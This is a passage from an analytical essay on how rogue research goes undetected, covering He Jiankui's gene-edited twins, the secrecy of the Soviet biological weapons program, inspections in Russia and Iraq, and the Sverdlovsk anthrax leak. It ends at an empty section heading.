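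The first meeting had no independent observer. He Jiankui ran the study and had several genetics businesses, and both observers, Yu and Deem, sat on the scientific advisory board of one of them, Direct Genomics. Yu later said that he and Deem had been chatting about something else, and that he had not known of any plan to implant edited embryos.

Trial registration is supposed to make research public early enough for others to object, but China's registry accepted He's entry as a "retrospective registration" after the twins' birth. The entry exposed the trial within 17 days, but only because a reporter came across it. The registry rejected the entry five days after the press found it, on 30 November 2018, because the team could not supply original data. A scientist with no interest in publishing would have had little reason to register the trial at all.

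Journals were the last formal check, and they could stop He only by discouraging him in advance. *Governing with public engagement* (Barlevy, Juengst and colleagues, 2024) suggests that he might never have tried if he had known early on that journals would refuse his work. He had some reason to expect otherwise. *Nature* at first considered the manuscript worth sending to reviewers, three people told MIT Technology Review. It dropped the paper on 26 November, after SUSTech disowned the research.

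A week later, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) had 11 reviewers reading the manuscript, about three times the usual number. One of them, the Harvard geneticist George Church, said that JAMA rejected it in January 2019. JAMA's editor, Howard Bauchner, would not discuss the submission, but he said that early breakthroughs often look unethical and later win acceptance. A scientist who had heard editors say this might well take the chance that a journal would be sympathetic. Refusing to publish also keeps other scientists from studying what went wrong. MIT Technology Review asked a dozen experts about He's manuscript, and all of them wanted to read it but opposed publishing it in a scholarly journal.

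### The people who knew

Ferrell later listed about sixty people outside the study who had known or suspected what He was doing before it became public, and he called them the "circle of trust". They included a Nobel laureate, business executives, people who helped write the 2017 National Academies report and at least one Chinese politician. Some knew about the plan years in advance, while others only suspected it or learned of the pregnancy once it was under way.

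Quake was among the first to know. He told AP, in a report carried by Sentinel Colorado (2018), that He had confided his interest in editing embryos for live births a few years earlier. Quake said he gave only very broad advice, which was to talk to mainstream scientists, meet the highest ethical standards and publish in a peer-reviewed journal. He later said that he had discouraged the experiment and, when He ignored him, had urged him to get proper approval. But when He told him of the pregnancy, Quake replied, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" An insider told MIT Technology Review that Quake also advised He to try *Nature* and offered contacts there. SUSTech's president accused Quake of giving instructions for the experiment. Stanford's review cleared Quake, Porteus and William Hurlbut, but the university did not publish its evidence.

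Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate at the University of Massachusetts Medical School, sat on Direct Genomics' scientific advisory board. When He Jiankui emailed him about the pregnancy, Mello gave one of the clearest scientific objections that He received, writing that He was risking the child's health without a true medical need and that the treatment would feed unfounded fears about HIV. Mello added, "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this."

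Matthew Porteus, a Stanford physician who had helped write the National Academies report, met He Jiankui in early 2018. He Jiankui told him that an ethics board had approved the study. Porteus spent at least half an hour explaining why the study was wrong and urged him to speak to senior colleagues in China. Porteus heard nothing more and assumed that He Jiankui had given up the idea. "In retrospect, I could have raised a hue and cry," Porteus told AP.

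William Hurlbut spent many hours with He Jiankui over about two years. Hurlbut saw him as a pleasant young man who needed guidance, and hoped that a friendship might prevent "foolish behavior". He Jiankui visited Hurlbut in June 2017, five days before the first consent meeting, but did not tell him that the study had begun. By the autumn of 2018, Hurlbut suspected that He Jiankui had tried to start a pregnancy, and admonished him again.

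Deem, by contrast, took part. Deem told AP that he had been present when some participants gave their consent, and that he believed they understood the risks. Deem also sat on the advisory boards of two of He's companies and held a small stake in both. Deem's lawyers later said he had done no human research on the project and had not met the parents of the edited children. Rice University said it had not known of his involvement. It opened an investigation but had published no findings by December 2019.

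Others in the circle reacted in different ways. Bill Efcavitch, an adviser to Direct Genomics, quietly hoped that the pregnancy would fail, for He's own sake. Steve Lombardi, a former head of the company that had first sold Quake's technology, warned He about the ethics but looked for investors in a business based on "genetic medical tourism". According to two unnamed sources, Pei Duanqing, a prominent Chinese stem cell scientist and an organiser of the Hong Kong summit, learned of the pregnancy a few months before the event and strongly criticised He. Pei declined to comment.

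### Why objections did not become reports

Many in He Jiankui's circle understood his plan and thought it wrong. They knew much more about gene editing than most hospital committees would, and several told him directly that they objected. Yet there is no record that any of them alerted an authority in time.

Some colleagues did not realise how far the work had gone. In early 2018, Porteus and Hurlbut thought they were discussing a proposal, but a first embryo transfer had already failed. Anyone who believed they had talked He out of the plan would have seen no need to report it. His claim of ethics approval may also have led colleagues to think that Chinese institutions already knew about the project and were responsible for dealing with it.

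Those who knew about or suspected the trial also relied on one another. Porteus knew that He was talking to Hurlbut and assumed that Hurlbut was discouraging him. If sixty people had each had an independent 5% chance of reporting the trial, the chance of at least one report would have been about 95%. That overstates the chance, since some people had only suspicions and others supported the work. Still, so many people probably stayed silent because of shared causes.

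Confidentiality was one reason that people who knew about the trial kept quiet. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis, who helped organise the 2015 Washington summit, blames an unwritten rule that scientists do not inform on colleagues. Researchers often agree not to repeat what they hear about unpublished work, mainly so that competitors cannot publish first. That custom also protects scientists who break norms. Some of He's confidants also had business ties or long friendships with him.

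People who objected could also stop hearing about the project. Before any pregnancy, Rudolf Jaenisch, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told He Jiankui that the idea was "nuts". He Jiankui, who kept detailed records of who supported him, never told Jaenisch anything more. Hurlbut stayed in touch for longer by being patient, but this depended on He Jiankui's trust, which a report to the authorities would have ended.

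Even a determined critic would have had trouble finding the right authority to alert. Musunuru said he would not have known whom to call in the Chinese government. *Germline genome modification through novel political, ethical, and social lenses* notes that many research institutions have whistleblowing policies, but a policy at Stanford is of limited use against a scientist in Shenzhen. Rice could at least have examined Deem's role earlier. Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, said the confidants had an ethical responsibility to speak up, though not a legal one.

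Baylis rejects the excuse that there was nobody to call, because any major newspaper would have wanted the story. Calling one was possible, but AP's experience suggests it would have been slow. Its reporters had a tip in April 2018 and spent months working out whether the claim was a hoax. AP had also promised He confidentiality in return for access, and it bound its outside reviewers to confidentiality too. One of them, Musunuru, kept the secret while worrying that He might be starting more pregnancies.

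He had good reason to worry. The second pregnancy was still at an early stage in late November, so the embryo transfer must have come months after He told his confidants about the first pregnancy. A report in April would have been too late to prevent the twins' conception, but it could still have prevented the third child's. Porteus might even have prevented the twins' conception by reporting He after their meeting, though the authorities would have had three months at most to act.

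The Chinese government could have acted quickly. On 29 November, three days after the story became public in China, it ordered He's team to stop work. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore, who co-chaired the Hong Kong summit, said of the scientific community that "we had no authority to stop him". Scientists did lack that authority, but they knew things that the government says it did not.

### Whether He was a rogue

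Baltimore called the affair a failure of self-regulation and blamed it on a lack of transparency. In this account, He Jiankui deceived a community that would otherwise have stopped him. The Guangdong investigators went further, saying that he had deliberately evaded supervision for personal fame and gain. *The trust game* (Braun and Meacham, 2019) reports that 122 Chinese scientists condemned the work as unfair to the many honest researchers in their country. A *Nature* editorial accused him of going "rogue", though the journal had been considering his paper days earlier.

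Church replied that He "had an awful lot of company to be called a 'rogue'". He also doubted that the Chinese government could have been surprised, given its capacity for surveillance and how little He Jiankui had done to hide his work. Cohen obtained a text message in which He Jiankui said he had discussed the timing of the announcement with a "mayor". Two of He's associates identified the mayor as a deputy mayor of a Shenzhen district, who did not respond to questions. The message suggests that a local official may have known about the births before the public did, but it does not show that the national government knew about the trial.

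Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine and William Hurlbut's son, argues that scientific leaders share the blame and find the story of a lone rogue convenient because it puts them "on the right side of history". In his view, a small expert group took it upon itself to decide how society should govern germline editing, and the limits it set in 2017 were not clear enough. Musunuru, who condemns He without reservation, also faults leading scientists. He argues that they should have called for an indefinite moratorium, and that He Jiankui treated their list of conditions as a checklist.

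He Jiankui's words partly support this criticism. Over dinner in Hong Kong, Alta Charo, a bioethicist who co-wrote the 2017 report, asked him whether he understood the importance of its principles. To her astonishment, he told her that he had complied with all the criteria. The summit's organisers then repeated the ambiguity in their closing statement, which Zou and colleagues quote. It called the risks too great for clinical trials but said that it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards them.

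Charo doubts that a moratorium would have made any difference to He. Richard Hynes, a biologist at MIT and another author of the report, says that reading it as permission for He is "straining the facts", since it set strict criteria and called for government regulation as well as self-regulation. Hynes concedes that self-regulation failed here but thinks it remains a useful addition to the law.

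The dates support Charo and Hynes. If the investigators are right, He began assembling his team in June 2016, eight months before the report appeared. The criteria also required that there be no reasonable alternative, and his team used one when it washed the sperm. The report may have helped him justify the trial to others and perhaps to himself, but it probably did not give him the idea.

The dispute is partly about whether a "rogue" must act alone. He Jiankui plainly did not, but someone with sixty confidants can still knowingly break an agreement, and he had told the Berkeley meeting that editing babies at that stage would be irresponsible. In that sense he was a rogue actor, whatever responsibility others bear.

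Baylis disagrees. She says He did exactly what science trains people to do, which is to be bold and get there first. Her argument explains his ambition well and suggests that others will feel the same pull, but it does not explain the forged papers and substituted blood samples that investigators say they found. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* noted in 2022 that much about the support He received from institutions and individual scientists remained unclear. Until more of that record becomes public, nobody can say very precisely how much blame each of them deserves.

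### A place to report

Two international groups concluded that scientists needed a place to report their concerns. In 2020 a commission of the US academies and Britain's Royal Society proposed an international mechanism to receive reports, pass them to national authorities and make them public. The International Science Council reproduces the recommendation.

The World Health Organization (WHO) set up an expert committee in December 2018, and the committee commissioned a study of whistleblowing. In its *Human genome editing* recommendations, published in July 2021, the committee found no evident way to report illegal or unsafe gene editing at the global level. It asked WHO to bring together regulators, academies, journals and funders to create a confidential reporting channel. The channel would need a clear way to submit a concern, a transparent process for investigating it, and protection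 for the person who raised it. At first, WHO would receive the reports and forward each one to whichever body could investigate and impose discipline.

Informal pressure had already had some effect by then. In 2019 a Russian researcher announced plans to edit the same gene, CCR5, in embryos for implantation. WHO's director-general urged regulators everywhere to refuse such requests, and Russia's health ministry said it would not approve the work. Medical Xpress' *UN calls for global database of human gene editing research* (2021) reported that Robin Lovell-Badge, a British biologist, knew of planned experiments in Russia, Ukraine and Turkey that informal pressure had stopped. He still wanted a formal channel. Informal pressure depends on someone with the right contacts hearing about a plan, and in the Russian case the researcher had announced it himself.

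The channel does not seem to exist. In July 2021 WHO said it would gather participants to develop one, according to UN News' *UN reports ‘leap forward’ in regulating DNA-altering technology to benefit all* (2021). Nearly three years later, Barlevy and colleagues, who included Charo, were still proposing a WHO-sponsored reporting agency as a long-term goal. As of May 2026, WHO's web page on human genome editing listed a governance framework, a registry of trials and a policy statement among the committee's results, but no reporting channel. It described the reporting of illegal and unsafe work as a continuing challenge. The committee had warned that WHO had limited resources and that there was little appetite for new mechanisms.

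The registry is a poor substitute, since it can only list what researchers submit. The committee warned that some stem cell clinics had registered treatments with little scientific basis to look legitimate and attract desperate patients. It asked for a small expert group to monitor entries and flag suspicious ones. Such monitoring might catch a careless offender, but He Jiankui did not register his trial until after the twins were born.

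Barlevy and colleagues warn that people might use a reporting channel to settle scores, that investigations could become cumbersome, and that scientists might still keep quiet to protect their reputations. One of their suggestions is to require designated staff at institutions that receive gene-editing funds to report specific acts, such as editing an embryo with the intention of implanting it. This would have removed some of the discretion that Porteus and Quake exercised, but only if the rule had covered their institutions and extended to work abroad.

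WHO would also have to pass each report to a national authority and rely on it to act. The Chinese government did act once the case drew worldwide attention, but a confidential report would not have put it under the same pressure. Barlevy and colleagues acknowledge that no mechanism exists for reporting a country that allows its scientists to do irresponsible research.

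## How the Soviet Union hid a weapons program behind a treaty

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and signed it in April 1972. By then its leaders had approved a large expansion of the weapons program that the treaty banned. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, yet outsiders had no reliable account of the program until a senior scientist defected in October 1989. The detection lag was almost 18 years, compared with 29 months at most for He Jiankui's trial.

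### Why the leadership expanded the program

The Soviet military had worked on biological weapons since 1928. By the late 1960s the program had stagnated, and some defence officials thought the country's growing nuclear arsenal made it unnecessary. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, credits two men with reviving the program.

One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and had suppressed the field until 1964. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up with Western genetic engineering, and he apparently decided that promising weapons was the quickest way to get it. According to a possibly apocryphal story, he said that the party would never pay for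 ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg interviewed thought Ovchinnikov had done the most to win the leadership over, and several said that weapons did not interest him personally. The other man was General Yefim Smirnov, who directed the existing program and wanted to keep it.

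Leitenberg (2014) told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved the weapons program's expansion at the end of 1971. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, describes a classified decree that the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers issued jointly that year. In 1972 the government set up a secret council to supervise the work, and in 1973 a second joint decree founded Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that would run much of it. Zilinskas thinks the 1971 decree had already ordered Biopreparat's creation.

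The Soviet government at first opposed Britain's proposal for a treaty banning only biological weapons, but in 1971 it agreed to negotiate. The British draft banned research and provided for on-site verification, but Leitenberg notes that the American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The Soviet government therefore knew when it signed that no inspector would have a right to visit its laboratories. Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision to expand the weapons program, including the high probability of keeping it secret.

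The military had its own reasons. The General Staff believed that the United States was ahead in strategic weapons, and it worried about China, whose troops had fought Soviet forces on the border in 1969. Secret weapons offered the advantage of surprise. They also cost a small fraction of what other arms cost, according to Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin.

Much of this history has had to be reconstructed, because the Russian government still keeps the documents from the time secret. Most of the people who have talked worked in Biopreparat, where even managers were not cleared to know what the leadership had discussed.

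### The supposed American program

Soviet scientists heard a simpler justification, that the Americans were doing the same thing. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks in front of journalists. The Soviet authorities were unimpressed, and when their health minister toured former American weapons facilities in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, said that the American program continued.

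The US government had helped spread this idea. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that a secret offensive program was still running. The National Security Council learned of the operation only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year. Leitenberg calls it "incomprehensibly foolish" but concludes, after interviewing Soviet officials and scientists, that it did not influence the decision to violate the treaty. He found no mention of the operation in the Central Committee documents he obtained, but these date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

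How sincerely people believed in an American program probably depended on their rank. Soviet intelligence never found one, and Zilinskas is confident that the heads of the KGB and of military intelligence knew from raw reports that the Americans had stopped. They may not have told anyone below them. A laboratory scientist could not check whether the program existed and could sincerely think of the work as defence. For the few who saw the intelligence, the supposed American program was probably a useful argument for a policy they already favoured.

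### How large it was

Smithson, who has visited 16 of the former weapons sites and interviewed more than a hundred Soviet weapons scientists, estimates that the program had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff. Roughly 30,000 worked for Biopreparat and 15,000 for the defence ministry. About 10,000 more worked for the agriculture ministry on weapons against crops and livestock. The health ministry and five institutes of the Academy of Sciences also took part.

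*Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 1999, gives different figures. It puts the total at about 70,000 people, including 40,000 in Biopreparat, and lists 47 non-military facilities and five military ones. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, since Smithson counts only the Biopreparat staff who worked on weapons, whereas the 1999 article seems to count all Biopreparat employees.

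These figures are not fully independent, because both sources draw on Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992. The CIA and the US defence department thought Alibek exaggerated how much the program produced, although Westerners who later visited its factories were astonished by their capacity. Russia has never published a full account that would settle the matter.

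### How the concealment worked

Biopreparat officially belonged to the medical and microbiological industry, but a defence ministry directorate funded it, supervised it and supplied most of its staff. It was easy to disguise because the Soviet Union already had a large civilian industry making medicines and dietary supplements. In 1974 the government issued another decree promoting biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry, which gave new institutes a legitimate reason to exist.

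Many Biopreparat plants made real drugs and veterinary products, some for export. A foreign buyer could deal with such a plant for years without seeing anything wrong. Satellites were little help either. Photographs of the weapons factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, one of the largest, gave no sign of what was inside the buildings.

The government also hid the program from most of its own officials. Internal documents referred to it as "special problems". Each participating ministry put the weapons work in a separate directorate with its own planning committee. The justice ministry kept separate courts, judges and lawyers for the program, so that even a legal dispute would not expose it. According to Zilinskas, the program had a higher classification than the nuclear weapons program because no treaty banned nuclear weapons.

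Within the laboratories, the main method was compartmentation. Smithson describes four levels of clearance. Scientists signed a promise of secrecy at each level.

| Level | What a scientist learned |
|---|---|
| First | The job is research on how viruses or bacteria cause disease |
| Second | The research will help defend the country against an American weapons program |
| Third | The work is offensive, and several weapons projects exist |
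| Fourth | The details of particular projects and some of the links between them |

Few people knew everything their own institute did, and only the most senior staff could learn about the whole program. Knowledge of the program was restricted within the military leadership too. Between 1990 and 1993, an American team interviewed former high-level Soviet planners about military strategy and published the results in two volumes. Zilinskas points out that neither contains the word "biological".

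Compartmentation did not keep the scientists completely ignorant. New recruits found it strange that they could not talk to colleagues in the next laboratory, and noticed heavy security around nearby buildings. Many suspected that their research would go into weapons, but suspicion alone gave them little to report. The second-level explanation gave them a morally acceptable reason to continue, although one scientist vomited within minutes of learning at that level that the work was for weapons. By the time a scientist learned that the work was offensive, he or she had already contributed to it for years and signed several promises of silence.

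The authorities also controlled where the scientists lived. Many worked in remote closed cities that did not appear on maps, and the KGB guarded the facilities and spied on the staff. In return, the scientists received good pay, access to special shops and holidays in reserved resorts. Only a few of the most trusted could travel abroad.

Anyone who objected to the program had no recourse through the press or parliament. Censors reviewed everything that newspapers and broadcasters put out, and the parliament approved whatever the party had decided. The state jailed critics or sent them to psychiatric institutions. Smithson reports that many scientists had moral objections to the work but believed they would face extreme consequences if they resigned.

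### Why so few people talked

If each of the 65,000 employees had independently had a one in 10,000 chance each year of telling a Western government about the program, the chance of a year passing without a disclosure would have been about 0.15%. The silence lasted almost 18 years, so most of the workforce must have shared the same reasons for it, such as fear, isolation, surveillance and the belief that the United States had its own program. Most employees also knew too little to give a useful account.

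In 1980 US intelligence had reports from four Soviet sources about an anthrax outbreak that had killed dozens in Sverdlovsk the year before. But no one with inside knowledge of the program got out until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Smithson and Leitenberg date his defection to October 1989, while Zilinskas gives March. Alibek followed in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

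He Jiankui's confidants also stayed silent, although they could speak freely and risked no more than a friendship or a business tie. A Soviet scientist risked prison or death and had much less information to pass on. Whistleblower protection might have helped in He's case, but it could not have helped in the Soviet case because the government that would have had to provide it was itself breaking the treaty.

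Defectors also needed interviewers who could understand what they described. Serguei Popov, who had done some of the program's most advanced work, said US intelligence officials did not interview him until eight years after he reached America. Even then, they mainly wanted to know whether former Soviet facilities might pass materials or knowledge to other countries. When Alibek described the program's genetic engineering, one American military scientist dismissed it as "sheer fantasy". US officials began to accept his account only after a veteran of the old American weapons program joined the interviews.

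### What Western governments had estimated

Western governments suspected the program long before 1989 but badly underestimated it. In a 1969 estimate, the CIA judged that the Soviet military was sceptical about biological weapons and had some ability to retaliate with them. It thought political considerations would weigh heavily against using them first. Nixon drew on this assessment when he renounced American biological weapons.

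By the 1980s US analysts had also identified at least seven military facilities and the secret council that supervised the program. They concluded from scientific publications that Soviet researchers were trying to alter pathogens genetically. Smithson shows that much of this was right. But Doug MacEachin, the CIA's chief of arms control, said that the estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they often went beyond the evidence.

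MacEachin's complaint was reasonable, given how little direct evidence the analysts had. But British and American experts also assumed that a country with nuclear weapons would have no use for biological ones, which made the reports easier for officials to dismiss. Pasechnik's account disproved that assumption and revealed a civilian complex much larger than the military one analysts had been tracking.

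### The trilateral inspections

The American and British governments first raised Pasechnik's revelations in private, asking the Soviet government in the spring of 1990 to end the program. According to Leitenberg, President George H.W. Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and their officials pressed the matter on as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the program existed, though Politburo documents prove he knew about it. In 1987 he had approved a five-year plan for it costing about a billion dollars.

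Gorbachev is otherwise remembered for deep cuts in nuclear and conventional arms, so his refusal is puzzling. Leitenberg suggests that Gorbachev was too weak to take on the military over this. His officers habitually lied to him, several Soviet republics were demanding independence, and food was running short in the cities. Western leaders had strong enough proof to confront him, but they could not make him act.

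The Politburo eventually agreed to let British and American experts visit some sites once staff had cleaned them up, hidden movable evidence and memorised cover stories. Gorbachev separately ordered weapons work to resume after the visits. Western experts went to seven research and production sites in 1991, 1993 and 1994. Despite the preparations, they found containment far beyond what the declared work required and buildings hardened as if against attack. They also concluded that their hosts were misrepresenting some of the research.

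In December 1991 a Soviet team that included Alibek began a return visit to American facilities. The Soviet Union collapsed before the team got home. Military leaders in Moscow then asked Alibek and other senior staff for reports that would help persuade the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, to keep the program and continue hiding it. Instead, in January 1992, Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, and he promised to end the work.

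That September, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia promised access to the defence ministry's biological facilities as well. A Russian deputy foreign minister publicly acknowledged that offensive work had continued until March 1992. But the same year, Russia declared to the other members of the treaty that the program had never achieved anything of military significance.

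The access never came. The agreement was reciprocal, so Russian negotiators could insist on settling definitions and ground rules before anyone visited a military site. They also demanded visits to American military laboratories overseas. The talks dragged on from 1993 until the parties abandoned them in 1996. President Bill Clinton appealed to Yeltsin several times, but Yeltsin had lost interest and left the generals who ran the program in their posts. Smithson also blames Washington and London for applying too little political and economic pressure.

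Western governments gained more access to weapons sites through funding than through the negotiations. The United States and the European Union paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, which gave American and European staff regular access to them. An international centre in Moscow gave research grants to former weapons scientists so that they would not sell their skills abroad. By early 1999 the recipients included 1,055 biologists, according to Issues in Science and Technology. A typical grant paid $400 to $700 a month, when senior scientists were owed about $100 and often went unpaid. Iran was reportedly offering as much as $5,000 a month.

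A few scientists went to Iran, but Leitenberg found that almost no weapons knowledge or material had spread from the program, and that the converted sites were doing legitimate work. The method depended on institutes that needed the money. The defence ministry refused access to its three main laboratories, which were still closed to outsiders when he testified in 2014.

### What inspectors found in Iraq

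Many governments hold that dual use makes a ban on biological weapons impossible to verify. Iraq is the best test of that view. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council sent a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Iraq's biological program had only about 500 people, tiny by Soviet standards, but its leaders worked as hard as the Soviets to hide it.

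Before the war, Western intelligence agencies had warned of such a program but knew few of its locations. They failed to identify Al Hakam, the purpose-built production site, although it was heavily secured and stood in the desert. Coalition aircraft bombed a baby milk factory that had nothing to do with weapons and missed every site where Iraq had put its filled bombs and warheads.

Iraqi officials destroyed the weapons before the inspectors came, scrubbed the facilities and converted Al Hakam to civilian production. In the late summer of 1991 the program's scientists had to sign a document accepting execution if they revealed anything. Some inspectors suspected from the first visit that the Iraqis were lying. They kept returning, and by 1995 they had enough evidence to force Iraq to admit that it had produced biological weapons agents. Al Hakam was destroyed in 1996.

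UNSCOM had some advantages specific to Iraq. Iraq had bought much of its equipment and supplies abroad under cover stories, so companies outside its control held records of the sales, whereas the Soviet program relied mainly on domestic suppliers. UNSCOM also had American satellite and spy-plane photographs. When the inspectors' findings contradicted the American analysts' reading of the photographs, UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekeus, brought the two groups together, and the analysts' work improved. In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had led the weapons effort, defected to Jordan with some of its secrets, so by the end of that year the inspectors were not the only source of information.

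Intelligence agencies did no better after inspectors left Iraq. In 2002 a US estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq's biological program was active and larger than before the Gulf War. The claim that it had mobile laboratories rested on one defector's account. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no active program. Analysts working from a distance had earlier missed a program that did exist.

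Smithson argues that UNSCOM disproved the belief that biological inspections cannot work. UNSCOM did show that trained people on site can recognise a hidden program, as visitors to Soviet laboratories had done in less time. But it needed four years, and Iraq could not refuse entry because it was defeated and under sanctions, whereas Russia is a nuclear power with a Security Council veto. The obstacle in Russia was political. The experts saw enough to conclude that Moscow was lying, but their governments could not get them into the military laboratories or force those laboratories to close.

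### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Russia once admitted that the Soviet program was offensive, but since Vladimir Putin took power at the end of 1999, it has said that the work was purely defensive and therefore legal. The U.S. State Department (2025) included Russia, China, North Korea and Iran in the biological weapons section of its April 2025 compliance report. According to The Washington Times (2025), the department warned that research in Russia raised concerns about the country's adherence to the treaty. Smithson quotes the department's finding that Russia was "extensively modernizing" facilities inherited from the Soviet program.

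Modernising a laboratory is not in itself a violation, and the United States is not a neutral judge of Russia. Russia's record justifies suspicion, but outsiders cannot confirm or dismiss the American finding while the military laboratories are closed to them.

The treaty still gives nobody a right of inspection. The United States rejected the last draft of a verification protocol in 2001. Verification is one of seven topics before the current working group. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), an account of the August session by an American non-profit organisation, reports progress on a system for reviewing new science, deep disagreement over export controls, and no breakthrough on verification. The working group is due to send its recommendations to a review conference in 2027.

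In 2025 the US government proposed an AI system to monitor compliance with the treaty. Smithson expects AI to help analysts sort through satellite images and other data, but she thinks inspections will still be needed for concrete evidence. The Soviet case supports her view, since so little of the program was visible from outside.

### Whether a state can be a rogue actor

The Soviet Union was a rogue actor in the sense used here because it knowingly broke its promise to other states. When the treaty took effect in 1975, a Soviet diplomat declared that his country had no biological weapons, and officials repeated such denials until 1992.

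The label "rogue" still fits the Soviet scientists awkwardly in some ways. It usually describes someone who defies the authorities above them, as He Jiankui did, but the Soviet scientists were obeying theirs. A colleague who exposed the program would have been breaking the rules. Many of the scientists had also joined without knowing what the work was for and could not safely leave. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov bear much more responsibility, because they campaigned for the program before anyone had ordered it.

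The treaty allowed a member that suspected a violation to raise it with the others or to withdraw. The Soviet government did neither, and it kept the benefits of membership while the United States remained disarmed. This weakens the possible defence that Soviet leaders felt no real agreement existed because they thought the Americans were cheating, though some officials may have sincerely thought so.

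It is also hard to say whose actions counted as the state's. Very few officials knew about the whole program, and diplomats who denied it may have believed what they said. The Russian president had promised to end the work, but after 1992 the defence ministry still kept its laboratories shut to outsiders and, according to Zilinskas, undermined his attempt to close the program. American and British negotiators could not tell whether the Russian government was still deceiving them or had lost control of its military.

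## How the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak was denied and then proved

On 2 April 1979, a decade before Vladimir Pasechnik defected, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 km east of Moscow. At least 66 people died. The accident gave outsiders their best early evidence of the Soviet weapons program. Western newspapers reported a leak within a year, but scientists did not publish proof of it until November 1994.

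### What officials told doctors and the public

Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mainly affects livestock. People usually catch it through the skin while handling infected animals, and most survive. Eating infected meat or inhaling the spores is much more dangerous. Doctors can rarely tell those two forms apart by symptoms alone, so infected meat was a believable explanation for an outbreak caused by airborne spores.

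The laboratory was in Compound 19, a closed military base in the south of the city. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, which draws on interviews with scientists, doctors and technicians, reports that the base's commander told the defence ministry about the accident and was ordered to keep quiet. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who later led the investigation, suspects instead that the lie began at the base. He argued in Statecraft's interview *How to Catch a Lab Leak* that a general who had just killed nearly a hundred Soviet citizens would not have wanted to tell Moscow. Either way, the military did not tell the city's health authorities what had happened.

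The first patients fell ill on 4 April. Bacteriologists confirmed anthrax on 11 April, and the next day doctors began sending suspected cases to a single hospital. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes a large civilian response in which the military took little or no part. Health teams visited patients' homes, disinfected kitchens and gave antibiotics to the households. From mid-April, clinics offered a vaccine to 59,000 adults in the worst-hit district, and about 80% of them received at least one dose.

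Officials told the public that the danger came from animals and their meat. Police shot stray dogs, and checkpoints on the roads from the south confiscated uninspected meat. On 18 April one district's health office issued 20,000 copies of a leaflet, which is reproduced in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988). The leaflet mentioned that anthrax could affect the lungs, but nearly all its advice was about animals and animal products. Meanwhile, fire brigades washed trees and the outsides of buildings, which would not protect anyone from contaminated meat.

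Some local officials never believed the explanation. Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher in the city, later called it "utter nonsense" in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*. He could tell from the pattern and timing of the cases that people had all breathed in the spores at the same time. He and his colleagues still spent months seizing and testing meat. The KGB took medical records from his office and ordered doctors to keep silent.

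### What the secrecy cost the victims

Inhaled anthrax usually kills within days of the first serious symptoms unless doctors treat it promptly. The case table Meselson and colleagues compiled gives some idea of what an early warning might have done. At least 14 people had died by the end of 10 April, the day before doctors knew the disease was anthrax. At least 27 of the others who died fell ill on 12 April or later, ten days or more after the leak.

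If the military had warned the city on 2 April, doctors could have recognised the first cases sooner and given preventive antibiotics to everyone who had been downwind. Health teams instead gave the antibiotics to patients' households, although many patients had breathed in the spores at work and their colleagues were often in more danger than their families. The vaccination campaign covered the right district but started about two weeks late. Nobody can say how many lives a warning would have saved, because most patients who reached hospital with the inhaled form died despite treatment.

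Relatives learned very little. CBS News described how the authorities took one man's family to his burial under police guard. His coffin, sealed in plastic and filled with chlorinated lime, went into one of dozens of fresh graves. Doctors told the family he had died of anthrax but not how he had caught it. Most of the death certificates that families later showed to investigators listed the cause as sepsis, a general term for a severe reaction to infection.

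In April 1992 the Russian government promised the families better pensions. A confidential cable sent that June, U.S. Embassy Moscow's *Visit of Matthew Meselson to Study the Causes and Characteristics* (1992), reported that none of the money had arrived and that local people hated the military. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reported that the survivors had apparently never received the money.

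### The American accusation

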